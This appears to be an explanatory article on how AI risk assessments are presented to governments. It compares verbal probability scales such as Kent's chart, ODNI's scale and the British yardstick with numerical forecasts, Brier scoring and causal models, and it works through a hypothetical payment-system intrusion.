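# How to present AI risk assessments to governments: probability words, numbers or causal models

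## What an AI risk assessment tells a decision-maker

An AI risk assessment is a judgement about a harm that artificial intelligence might cause or make easier. The assessor is whoever makes the judgement, for example an intelligence agency, an AI company or a panel of scientists. The decision-maker is the minister, official or legislator who receives it and has to choose what to do about the risk.

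Assessors present these judgements in three main formats. Some use probability words, such as "likely" or "remote chance". Some give a point probability, a single number for the chance that a stated event happens by a stated date. Others set out a causal model, which describes the steps from a cause to a harm and what each step depends on, often alongside rival explanations. The formats convey different information, and their advocates disagree about how officials use each one.

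### Probability, severity, confidence and mechanism

Suppose a finance minister wants to know the risk that an AI-enabled intrusion stops the national payment system for more than a day within two years. An AI-enabled intrusion is a break-in to computer systems in which the attackers use AI for some of the work. During such a stoppage, banks cannot settle with one another, wages do not arrive and most cards fail. An assessor could usefully tell the minister how probable the stoppage is (probability), how bad it would be (severity), how sound the basis for the judgement is (confidence) and how the stoppage would come about (mechanism).

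The probability of an event depends partly on how severe it must be to count. "More than a day" is a threshold of harm, and lowering it to an hour would raise the probability, because short outages are more common than long ones. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged it "highly likely" that AI-powered malware would feature in a ransomware attack on the country's critical infrastructure by 2028. Such an attack might only lock the billing office of one water company. A minister who applied "highly likely" to a day without payments would be using the probability of a broader category that includes much less severe attacks.

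With both quantities, the minister can calculate an expected loss, which is the probability multiplied by the cost. If a stoppage of that length would cost $2 billion and has a 10% chance of happening, the expected loss is $200 million. An independent backup system that costs $50 million and halves the probability would cut the expected loss by $100 million, so on this reckoning it is worth buying. But to estimate how much the backup would reduce the probability, the minister also needs to know the mechanism, meaning how the stoppage would happen and whether a backup would prevent it. Without that, the minister can calculate the expected loss but can't tell what to buy to reduce it.

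Confidence is the hardest of the four to separate from the rest. Two assessors might both put the chance of a stoppage at 10%, but one has twenty years of outage records and the results of a staged attack on the payment system, while the other has only asked three colleagues. The minister should treat the two estimates differently. In the second case, a staged attack may be the best thing to fund next, since its result could change the estimate a lot.

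*Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) on how intelligence analysts must work, distinguishes the likelihood of an event from confidence in the basis for the judgement. Analysts express confidence with a label such as "high" or "low", which reflects the judgement's logic, the quantity and quality of the sources, and the analyst's understanding of the topic. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

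The ban on combining statements of probability and confidence arose because senior readers found the combination confusing, according to a US National Intelligence University paper written in 2019 and released by the government five years later (NIU, 2024). The Defense Intelligence Agency had tried to separate the two as early as 1976, using percentages for probability and letters for confidence in the source material, but it abandoned the experiment. Most agencies later adopted three confidence levels without agreeing on the criteria for assigning them. All of them gave most weight to sourcing, while some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the potential for deception. One analyst complained in an internal discussion that colleagues were trying to "communicate on one scale concepts that require at least two scales".

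Even when probability and confidence are reported on separate scales, they constrain each other. NIU illustrates this with a pair of forecasts about imaginary countries. "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow", followed by a statement of moderate confidence, is plausible. "Almost certainly", followed by low confidence, is nonsensical, presumably because thin evidence cannot support near-certainty. This reasoning is harder to apply to AI risk, because an assessor may think a disaster very unlikely, which is close to being almost certain that it will not happen, while admitting that the evidence is poor. That combination can still make sense if the probability is low because many things would have to go wrong together. The assessor ought then to list those things, which amounts to describing the mechanism.

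### Who sends governments these assessments

Official threat assessments come from intelligence and security agencies, which can draw on classified material. A current example is the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which covers the period to 2028. British assessments of this kind state most of their judgements in probability words.

AI companies, including Anthropic, write risk reports on their own models. The evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's 2026 report in October. A company assessing its own model has better access to the evidence than anyone else and the most to lose from an alarming conclusion.

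The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) was written for many governments, with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. It makes no specific policy recommendations. Its stated purpose is closer to informing decisions, so that institutions can act in proportion to the "severity and likelihood" of each risk. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), a paper on models that anyone can download, describes how the report separates risk identification, which lays out the pathways by which a threat could become a harm, from risk analysis, which then judges how likely and how severe the harm is and whether it warrants further action. A government can easily receive the results of only one of these tasks, such as a list of pathways without probabilities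 or a probability with no account of how the harm would come about.

Expert forecasts are the fourth kind. Forecasters usually give numbers and dates, and they may have no special access. Bengio and colleagues include forecasts that they developed with the Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that studies how to elicit and test predictions. Those forecasts cover what AI systems will be able to do, but not how much harm will follow. The answer to the minister's question about payments depends on the quality of the network's defences as well as a model's ability to break in, and a forecaster of AI capabilities may know nothing about those defences.

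These kinds of assessment overlap, since a scientific report can contain forecasts. They also go out of date at different speeds. Bengio and colleagues used evidence from before December 2025, which is a long time ago in this field, while a security agency can issue a new warning within days.

### One risk in three formats

The minister's question about the payment system could come back in any of these sentences:

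- "It is very unlikely that an AI-enabled intrusion will stop the national payment system for more than a day within two years."
- "There is a 10% chance that an AI-enabled intrusion will stop the national payment system for more than a day within two years."
- "Intruders could use AI to exploit a known flaw in a supplier's old software before the supplier fixes it, cross from there into the payment system, disable the main system and its backup together, and leave the operators unable to restore service within a day."

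Both the minister and the probability are invented. The first two sentences agree, at least for a reader who knows the American probability scale, the official list of numerical ranges for probability words, in which ODNI sets "very unlikely" at 5% to 20%. Only the third sentence describes how the stoppage would happen, but it gives no indication of probability, so a reader could finish it believing the event to be nearly inevitable or barely conceivable. None of the three states how confident the assessor is in the judgement. An assessor who followed the American rule would add that in a separate sentence, for example: "Our confidence in this judgement is low, because we have not seen the results of any test of the backup."

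An assessor can combine the formats by giving each step of the causal account its own probability, assuming the earlier steps have already happened. Suppose intruders have an 80% chance of getting into a supplier, then a 50% chance of reaching the payment system, then a 50% chance of disabling both the main system and the backup, and there is then a 50% chance that the operators need more than a day to recover. The chance of the whole sequence is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10%. Other routes to the same stoppage, such as through a bribed employee, would raise the total probability.

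Laying out the account this way also shows where evidence exists and where it is missing. The first step is well supported. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC expects attackers will likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes how fast the relevant skill is growing. The institute tracks how long a hacking task a model can finish on its own. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its estimate the previous November had been 8 months, and two later models went well beyond both trends. Attackers also have plenty of motive. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* reports that the NCSC counted 200 attacks linked to hostile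 states on Britain's critical infrastructure, which includes finance, in the first five months of 2026.

None of this helps to estimate whether the backup would fail along with the main system, or how long recovery would take. An assessor who knew only the published evidence on AI could write much about the first 80% but little about the three 50% figures, which account for most of the reduction to 10%. An indicator is an observable event that would show that a step has occurred or which of several explanations is right. Given this gap in the evidence, a failed recovery drill at the payment operator would be a better indicator than another impressive test score from an AI model.

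### What counts as changing a decision

An assessment changes a decision if, because of it, the decision-maker chooses a different option, acts at a different time, or asks for more information before choosing. The definition has to refer to conduct so that an outsider can check it. Officials may praise an assessment, remember it for years or become more worried, and still do what they were already going to do.

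Suppose the finance minister had planned to leave the payment system alone and review it in next year's budget. The assessment could lead the minister to choose a different option by funding the backup now, change the timing by moving the review to this month, or request information by ordering a staged attack on the system before deciding. If the minister reads the assessment with interest but still waits for the budget, the decision has not changed. This may not be a failure, since a sound assessment can confirm a sensible plan.

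The "what would otherwise have happened" part of the definition is hard to establish. In an experiment, researchers can estimate it by randomly giving similar officials the same facts in different formats and comparing their choices. Inside a government the decision happens once, so an observer has to rely on records of what the officials intended beforehand. For example, Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, report that OpenAI at first restricted its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess its capabilities. OpenAI then launched the model publicly on 9 July 2026. The episode appears to combine a request for information with a change of timing. But readers can't tell from this account whether a phrase, a number or a scenario led the officials to ask, or whether they would have asked anyway.

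More information or more time does not always help. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The *Preliminary Report* of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, launched in July 2026, gives the same warning. A minister who orders a staged attack might be filling the most important gap in the assessment, or might be delaying a choice that the evidence already supports.

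Changing a decision and improving it need separate tests, because an assessor who cared only about changing it could exaggerate. ODNI requires American intelligence analysts to deliver their work in time for readers to act on it and to address its implications, but bars them from shaping a judgement to promote a policy. A less obvious danger is that an honest assessor picks a format that sways readers for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Readers who can easily picture each of the four steps to a payment stoppage may forget that the probability of all four happening is 10%. A bare "10%" can look like a measurement when it is three colleagues' guess. A busy minister may stop reading at "very unlikely", even though the expected loss is $200 million.

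One way to tell whether a format informs or merely persuades is to vary the evidence as well as the format. Researchers could give two groups of officials assessments of the payment system in the same format, one based on strong evidence and the other on weak evidence. If the format informs its readers, the groups should choose differently, with perhaps more of the second group asking for a test of the backup before paying for a new one. If both groups fund the backup in equal numbers, the format is persuading them, but they are not responding to the strength of the evidence.

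The outcome of a single decision is a poor guide to whether the decision was right. If the minister buys the backup and two years pass without an intrusion, that does not show that the money was wasted. With a 10% risk, there would be no intrusion nine times in ten, even without the backup.

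## The case for a fixed scale of probability words

Official probability scales go back to a misunderstanding in 1951, when Sherman Kent sat on the CIA's Board of National Estimates. The board oversaw the drafting of National Intelligence Estimates, the joint judgements of the American intelligence agencies. In 1964, Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* described the misunderstanding and proposed a remedy that American and British agencies now use in modified form.

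### A "serious possibility"

In early 1951 American officials feared that the Soviet Union and its satellite states would invade Yugoslavia, whose leader, Tito, had broken with Moscow. In an early version of the CIA's *NIE-29* (1951), analysts wrote that the satellites were capable of attacking that year and that the possibility "cannot be overlooked", but that recent evidence neither proved nor disproved that they intended to attack. The analysts also thought Yugoslavia could hold out considerably longer if Western weapons arrived several months before an invasion. Anyone deciding whether to send weapons therefore needed to know early how likely an invasion was.

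In the final text, which came out in March, the agencies called an attack in 1951 "a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds they meant. Kent replied that his own were about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed on the wording, what chance they had meant. One had meant about 20%, another about 80%, and the rest fell in between. This troubled Kent more than the chairman's misreading did. The board had never agreed on the chance of an attack, and nobody had noticed because everyone could accept the phrase. The office had already published 28 estimates, and Kent wondered how many had the same fault.

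Kent and Maxwell Foster, a lawyer on the board, drew up a chart of words and odds. They first attached a number to each of eleven phrases, but abandoned that version because their evidence could not support such fine distinctions. They then started from the numbers and settled on five steps: "almost certainly not" (about 7%), "probably not" (30%), "chances about even" (50%), "probable" (75%) and "almost certain" (93%). Each step had a margin of 5 to 12 percentage points.

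Kent and his colleagues kept "possible" for events that are neither certain nor impossible but whose odds nobody can estimate, and they banned modifiers in front of it. Kent hoped that a bare "possible" would prompt readers to make contingency plans, but he thought this would work only if analysts did not overuse the word on trivial matters.

### Poets and mathematicians

Kent called the colleagues who resisted the chart "poets" and his own side "mathematicians". The poets believed that a writer on uncertain human affairs could convey only a general sense. They liked phrases such as "may well", which suggest odds that the evidence cannot support. Kent considered this fudging. One poet replied that it was Kent who lacked rigor, because artificial definitions gave ordinary language a "bogus precision".

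Kent conceded to the poets that there were probably as many poets reading estimates as writing them, and that these readers would miss the exact meaning of "probable" however carefully the writer had chosen it. Any fixed scale has this weakness. *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis* (Dhami, 2018) describes an experiment in which even professional analysts gave the official terms meanings that differed from the official ranges.

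The mathematicians in each office had invented a different scale. Interpreters of aerial photographs wrote "possible" roughly where Kent would have written "probable", and "probable" where he would have written "almost certain". An official who read reports from several offices could therefore misread them, even if each office used its words consistently.

Kent gave up on getting the chart into every estimate. The Defense Intelligence Agency did print it inside the covers of its own estimates in 1975, according to *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges*, a history by Marchio, a senior evaluator of American intelligence analysis. Wider change came only after the mistaken 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons. Mark Lowenthal, a senior official at the time, asked for a page explaining what estimates meant by terms such as "likely". Marchio records that Lowenthal later called the page an intellectual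 success but wondered whether policymakers ever read it when they read an estimate.

### The American and British scales

ODNI made a single scale compulsory across the American agencies in January 2015. In *If the Weatherman Can*, written while the change was in draft, Marchio (2014) described the scale as an adaptation of Kent's chart. The British equivalent is the "probability yardstick" of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), the body that leads on standards for analysts across government. The ranges below come from the American directive and the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

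| American terms | Range | British term | Range | Gap before the next British term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| almost no chance; remote | 1–5% | remote chance | above 0% to about 5% | 5–10% |
| very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% | highly unlikely | about 10–20% | 20–25% |
| unlikely; improbable | 20–45% | unlikely | about 25–35% | 35–40% |
| roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% | realistic possibility | about 40% to below 50% | 50–55% |
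| likely; probable | 55–80% | likely or probable | about 55–75% | 75–80% |
| very likely; highly probable | 80–95% | highly likely | about 80–90% | 90–95% |
| almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% | almost certain | about 95% to below 100% | none |

The American ranges meet at their edges, so a 20% chance is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely". The British ranges leave gaps, and an analyst whose estimate falls in one has to round it up or down. The oddest gap is at 50%, which leaves the yardstick with no term for an even chance. The assessor who put three steps of the payment-system account at 50% would have to call each one either a "realistic possibility" or "likely". Dhami criticised an earlier British scale for the same fault, arguing that it could force analysts to distort their judgements. The harm is probably small, since the gaps are only about five percentage points wide and most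 of the boundaries are approximate.

The differences between the countries could matter more. An American analyst can call a 44% chance "unlikely", while a British one would call it a "realistic possibility", which sounds much more worrying. The British term also breaks Kent's rule against putting adjectives in front of "possibility", although it has a published range.

The lowest step of the scale causes the most trouble for catastrophic AI risks. If a disaster would cost $100 billion, the expected loss is $100 million at a probability of 0.1% and $5 billion at 5%. A British analyst would call both probabilities a "remote chance", and the American scale has no term for anything below 1%. Kent and his successors built their scales for questions such as whether one country would invade another, where the difference between 0.1% and 5% rarely changes the decision.

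Neither scale seems to have changed recently. The UK government published its current guidance on 24 March 2025 and had not updated it by June 2026. ODNI has amended its directive since 2015, but the amendments concern an ombudsman and annual training. ODNI's list of current policies, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included the directive in April 2026.

### Why agencies prefer words to numbers

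Dhami notes that people generally find it easier to express uncertainty in words, particularly when a question has an answer that they do not know. An analyst judging a foreign government's plans from scraps of evidence may well settle on "probably" without ever estimating a number. But without a fixed scale, analysts choose very different words. Dhami cites a study in which 119 CIA analysts together listed 170 phrases they used for probability. A fixed scale lets analysts keep using words but reduces the choice to a handful.

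The agencies' main stated reason for using words instead of numbers is that numbers look more exact than the evidence behind them. The UK government says it avoids figures such as 55% because readers might take them as overly precise, when most intelligence judgements are not based on quantitative data. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) quotes a 2007 US National Intelligence Estimate whose drafters warned that precise numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". It also quotes a DIA memorandum of 5 January 2015, three days after ODNI issued its scale, telling analysts that the agency "does not condone the use of probability percentages in its products".

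When the DIA put percentages in its reports in 1976, several of the analysts involved warned that readers might see more precision than the data, or an analyst's hunch, could justify. The DIA surveyed 750 readers, and Marchio found that most of the 128 who replied favoured the percentages. That could support either side, because many of them said the numbers gave them more confidence in the DIA's judgements, which is what the critics feared.

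The worry about false precision is not enough to justify using words, though. It counts against writing "63%", but an analyst could write "55% to 75%" and claim no more precision than "likely" does on the British scale. Preferring the word requires believing that readers treat even a numerical range as more scientific than it is, or that analysts think less clearly if they have to use numbers at all. Canadian analysts had another objection to numbers in research that Dhami cites. They worried, among other things, that managers could use numbers to grade their performance, because numbers are easy to check against events. That may be a good reason for an analyst to dislike numbers, but a minister would want the assessments to be checked.

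The best argument for a fixed scale is that it makes people in a large organisation commit to judgements that others can compare. Had Kent's board been obliged to pick one of five steps in 1951, the member who thought the chance of an attack was 20% would have had to argue with the member who thought it was 80%. The UK government similarly argues that rigorous use of the yardstick makes analysts commit themselves and avoid sentences such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which suggest a judgement without making one. Under its *PHIA Common Analytical Standards*, analysts who use any other probability language should explain what it means. An editor who knows nothing about the subject can enforce a rule like that, and a shared scale lets a minister compare judgements from agencies that have not consulted each other.

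A fixed scale helps only if people use it. In *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, published in The Cipher Brief, a former American analyst claims that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they wrote and edited followed the official framework. The analyst considers seven steps too many, recalls several debates over whether something was "likely" or "very likely", and proposes four. This is one person's recollection. The analyst still thinks words work better than percentages, but after describing analysts as "quite unlikely" to consult the scale, adds in brackets that this means less than 30 percent.

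### The scale applied to AI

The NCSC used the yardstick in two public assessments of how AI would affect hacking, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024) and *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025). Readers can use the ranges in the table to turn the assessments' judgements into numbers and try to check them.

In 2024 the NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly" make cyber attacks more frequent and more damaging by January 2026. "Almost certainly" means a probability of at least 95%. Counting attacks is much easier than showing that AI caused an increase. The NCSC suggested treating a rise in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks as a sign that attackers had harnessed AI. This is a poor indicator, because attacks can also increase when a war starts or when more victims pay ransoms. Even the 200 state-linked attacks on British infrastructure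 in early 2026 don't show whether AI caused an increase without evidence of how the attackers carried them out.

In the same assessment, the NCSC judged that more advanced uses of AI were "unlikely to be realised before 2025", which means a 25% to 35% chance that they would be. This judgement seems to have held up. In May 2025 the NCSC listed what attackers were almost certainly already doing with AI, including researching victims, looking for software flaws and "basic malware generation", whereas its earlier example of an advanced use was generating advanced malware. But the NCSC never defined "advanced" precisely, and it is also the main source of the evidence that its judgement was right.

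One correct "unlikely" judgement is weak evidence of an assessor's calibration, because an event with a 30% chance fails to happen seven times in ten. A useful test would be to collect many judgements labelled "unlikely" and check whether about three in ten of the events happened. A fixed scale makes this test possible without asking analysts for an exact probability. The NCSC said its 2025 assessment built on the earlier one, but it did not score the earlier judgements.

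One judgement from 2025 was that the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" was "unlikely to 2027", and that skilled people would need to stay involved. On the yardstick, "unlikely" means a chance of between one in four and about one in three. Kent had noted in a footnote that a 30% chance of something very important is highly significant, but that a writer who calls it "unlikely" will probably sound much more dismissive than intended. A minister who would set aside an "unlikely" attack might spend a lot of money to guard against the same attack if told that its chance was one in three.

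In early December 2026 that judgement is still unresolved, partly because "to 2027" could mean the beginning or the end of the year. Recent evidence counts against it, since models' ability to hack unaided has grown faster than either trend the AI Security Institute estimated. The range of 25% to 35% now looks too low if a demonstration on a test network counts as "development", but test results are weaker evidence if only an attack on a real victim counts.

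Some of the NCSC's other judgements would be hard to get wrong. Five of the six key judgements in 2025 contain "almost certain" or "almost certainly", mostly about a general direction, such as AI continuing to make parts of an intrusion more efficient. Those five also contain one "realistic possibility", or 40% to just under 50%, that critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027. But the NCSC made this estimate conditional on defences lagging or staying as they are, and didn't say how likely that was. In 2024 it had likewise assumed no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI". Kent had seen colleagues handle difficult questions this way, making an estimate depend on several "ifs" and hoping that the reader would keep them in mind.

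The scale did not prevent wording errors either. A table in the 2024 assessment ranks how much AI would help different attackers, from "minimal uplift" to "significant uplift", but one entry reads "realistic possibility of uplift", which gives a probability instead of a size. Neither assessment gives a confidence rating for any of its judgements, although British guidance treats confidence as separate information that readers need.

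The NCSC's more recent assessment, which runs to 2028, makes a judgement about ransomware that is easier to test than its earlier one. In 2024 the NCSC expected that better access for novice criminals would "likely contribute to the global ransomware threat", which almost any attack could be said to confirm. In 2026 it judged that AI-powered malware was "highly likely" to feature in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028. That means an 80% to 90% chance of a specific kind of event by a set date, and investigators who recover the malware from such an attack could find out whether it happened.

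## The case for numerical probabilities

Advocates of numerical probabilities would have written "85%" or "80% to 90%" where the NCSC wrote "highly likely" about ransomware. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman, the economist Richard Zeckhauser and the psychologists Philip Tetlock and David Mandel did much of the research behind this view. They accept that such numbers are usually personal judgements rather than calculations. But an analyst who picks a term from an official scale has already judged roughly how likely the event is, and giving a number conveys more of that judgement to the reader.

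In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that a group of Cuban exiles could overthrow Fidel Castro at about 30%. Their written report to President Kennedy said only that the plan had "a fair chance of success" (Friedman, Baker et al., 2018, *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*). The officer who wrote the report expected readers to take this as "not too good". Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable and approved the Bay of Pigs invasion, which failed. Giving him the number could have prevented the misunderstanding. A fixed scale for probability words could have done so too, but only if Kennedy had known the scale.

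Numbers also make disagreement harder to overlook. In 2017 American intelligence agencies reported that President Putin had interfered in the previous year's election to help Donald Trump. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" in this, while the National Security Agency (NSA) had only "moderate confidence". Friedman and colleagues point out that the key judgements used none of the terms on the probability scale printed in the same report. A reader could not tell whether the NSA thought the claim less probable or merely trusted the evidence less. If the CIA had written, say, 95% and the NSA 70%, the president could have asked why they differed. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) describe a case in which advisers did give President Obama a spread of probabilities, for whether Osama bin Laden was living in Abbottabad, though Obama found it confusing.

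A minister who receives several forecasts of the same event has to combine them. In eight experiments with 7,334 people, Mislavsky and Gaertig (2022), in *Combining Probability Forecasts*, found that people tend to average two advisers' numbers but are more inclined to add up their words, so that "likely" and "likely" become "very likely". In an example from Teigen (2022), *Combining verbal forecasts*, most people settled on 60% to 69% after two forecasts of 60% to 69% that a share price would rise, but after two forecasts of "rather likely", many thought the rise "quite likely" or even "very likely".

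A combined forecast should sometimes be closer to certainty than the individual forecasts behind it. If two advisers start from even odds and each reaches 60% on separate evidence, the combined probability is about 69%. If both reached 60% from the same report, it is still 60%. With numbers, an assessor can choose the calculation that fits the case. The Good Judgment Project, a research programme that recruited thousands of volunteer forecasters, averaged their probabilities, gave more weight to people with better records and then moved the result closer to 0% or 100%. The project won a forecasting tournament sponsored by the American intelligence agencies' research arm.

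Numbers also help with chains of events, such as the four steps to a payment stoppage. If the assessor had called each step "likely", which means 55% to 75% on the British scale, the chance of all four would have been between 9% and 32%. A reader who saw "likely" four times could easily conclude that the stoppage was likely.

### Scoring a forecast

An assessor who gives numbers can find out later how good they were. The usual measure is the Brier score. Count an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, subtract the forecast probability, and square the difference. Friedman and colleagues use a forecast that Syria's President Assad had a 60% chance of losing power by the end of 2018:

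- If Assad loses power, the score is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16.
- If Assad stays, the score is (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36.

Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to every question always gets 0.25. Exaggerating makes the expected score worse. An assessor who believes the chance is 60% can expect an average score of 0.24 by reporting 60%, but 0.33 by reporting 90% to sound decisive. Assad was still president at the end of 2018, but one result is weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy, so researchers average the score over many forecasts.

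Scores also show whether an assessor is overconfident or underconfident. Mandel and Alan Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found them underconfident. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) found overconfidence among 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The officials estimated the chances that various statements were true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Their average Brier score was 0.280, so they would have done better by answering 50% every time. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 57% of the time.

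The officials who answered with official probability words were overconfident too. The statements they called "almost certain" were true only 68% of the time. So the overconfidence is not a reason to prefer words, and numbers made it easy to measure and explain. At the start of the survey, Friedman showed a random group of officials how overconfident earlier participants had been, which took about two minutes to read. That group's average score was 0.274, against 0.291 for officials who had not seen it. These were quick survey answers, so finished assessments may be better.

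Numbers may still do some harm. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser found in their earlier experiments that estimating in numbers magnified overconfidence, particularly among the weaker assessors. An agency that switched to numbers but never scored them would risk this harm without getting the main benefit.

### What rounding loses

Researchers can test the claim that analysts can't judge political events more finely than a few words allow. Friedman and colleagues took 888,328 numerical forecasts that 1,832 people made for the Good Judgment Project between 2011 and 2015. The 380 questions included whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a particular date and how fast China's economy would grow in a given quarter. The researchers rounded the forecasts to be only as precise as various verbal categories and measured how much this reduced their accuracy.

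To imitate a probability word, they moved each forecast to the midpoint of the word's range. ODNI's "likely" runs from 55% to 80%, so forecasts of 57% and 78% both became 67.5%. They repeated this with seven equal ranges, which matched another American scale of the time. Three equal ranges stood for low, moderate and high confidence, since readers often treat confidence levels as probabilities. Two ranges stood for phrases such as "we judge", which suggest only that a claim is probably true. An increase in a question's average Brier score from 0.160 to 0.200 after rounding counted as a 25% loss. The table gives the average loss across questions.

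| Forecasters | Brier score before rounding | ODNI's seven ranges | Seven equal ranges | Three ranges | Two ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters (the top 2% each year) | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

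ODNI's scale performs fairly well here. A loss of 0.7% would move a score of 0.153 to about 0.154, a difference few ministers would notice. The results are much worse for agencies that rely on "we judge" or "high confidence" to convey a probability.

Rounding reduced the accuracy of the best forecasters most, although the percentages exaggerate the loss. Superforecasters often gave probabilities near 0% or 100% and were right, so their original errors were tiny. Someone who puts the chance of an event at 2% gets an error score of 0.0004 if it doesn't happen. Rounding the forecast to 25%, the midpoint of the lower of two ranges, raises the score to 0.0625, which is 156 times as large but still good. On the median question, rounding to ODNI's ranges raised superforecasters' error scores by only 1.7%.

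The loss from rounding also depended on the probability. With seven equal ranges, superforecasters lost 86% on average on forecasts in the lowest or highest range (up to 14%, or from 86%), but only about 2% on forecasts near even odds. Forecasters as a whole lost an average of 3.4% in those extreme ranges, although the median change was a slight improvement. Some of them had presumably been overconfident, so rounding a forecast of 2% to 7%, for example, reduced their error when the event happened.

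Analysts seem able to learn to make fine distinctions between probabilities, and Kent's "poets" could probably do so with some practice. The average superforecaster could usefully distinguish about 11 levels of probability. Among forecasters in general, those who had received an hour's training in probability or worked in groups could distinguish more levels than their peers. Education, numeracy and style of thinking made little difference once Friedman and colleagues had allowed for forecasting skill.

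All the participants worked in numbers, so the study can't show how accurate they would have been if they had thought in words from the start. They also made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed. A government that wants to know about AI risks over the next five years needs forecasts that are harder to make.

### When a safeguard is worth its cost

Small differences in probability matter most when they fall on either side of the point where a decision changes. Suppose the finance minister could buy a safeguard for $20 million that would certainly prevent the $2 billion loss from a stoppage of the payment system. Buying it makes sense if the expected loss is greater than the cost:

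probability × $2 billion > $20 million

Dividing both sides by $2 billion gives a threshold of 1%. If the chance of a stoppage is 0.9%, the expected loss is $18 million and the safeguard costs more than it saves. If the chance is 4%, the expected loss is $80 million and the minister should buy it. The British term "remote chance" covers both probabilities, so the minister could not decide from that term alone.

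Someone could redraw the scale with a boundary at 1%, where the American term "remote" already starts. But if the safeguard's price rose to $60 million, the threshold would be 3%, in the middle of the American range. The threshold depends on the cost and the loss, which the assessor may not know. An assessor who gives a number doesn't need to know them, because the minister can compare the number with whatever threshold applies. The minister can also do this with a range. At the original price, "between 2% and 6%" would be enough to settle the choice, while "between 0.5% and 2%" includes the threshold, so better evidence might be worth paying for.

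The rule assumes that the safeguard always works. If it only halved the chance of a stoppage, the threshold would double to 2%. The rule also treats the size of the loss as known, and gives a small chance of a huge loss the same weight as a certain loss with the same expected value. A government that could not easily absorb a $2 billion shock might reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid it, as people do when they insure a house. The rule also ignores side effects and the option of waiting for more information.

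The hardest assumption to meet is that somebody can tell a 0.9% chance from a 4% chance, and it is seriously doubtful that anyone can do this for AI risks. The study of 888,328 forecasts doesn't establish it, because the study's lowest range, 0% to 14%, includes both figures. The Brier score barely changes with an error of this size. Reporting 0.9% when the true chance is 4% worsens the expected score by about 0.001, the same as reporting 50% when the true chance is 53.1%. An assessor could therefore have an excellent record and still give the minister the wrong answer about the safeguard.

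A minister who buys the safeguard to avoid the expected loss is still acting as if the chance were above 1%, even if nobody has stated a number. Friedman and colleagues argue that nobody can logically support a high-stakes decision without believing that success is probable enough to justify the cost. In *War and Chance* (2019), Friedman likewise writes that a sound choice sometimes logically requires assessing probability. On this view, the minister relies on an estimate either way, and colleagues can examine it only if it is stated.

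### Risk thresholds for frontier AI

Some proposals for governing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, would put numbers of this kind into the rules. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of limit. A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, such as break into a company network unaided. A risk threshold sets how much risk is too much. For example, it might require that a model not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of economic damage by more than a set number of percentage points. According to the *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, risk thresholds typically combine a probability with an amount of harm, such as a number of deaths.

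Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate. A company can test in its own laboratory whether a model can break into a network. To estimate the probability of harm, it would also have to know who will attack and how good the victims' defences are. A limit on the increase in risk also needs a baseline, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes how developers choose different ones.

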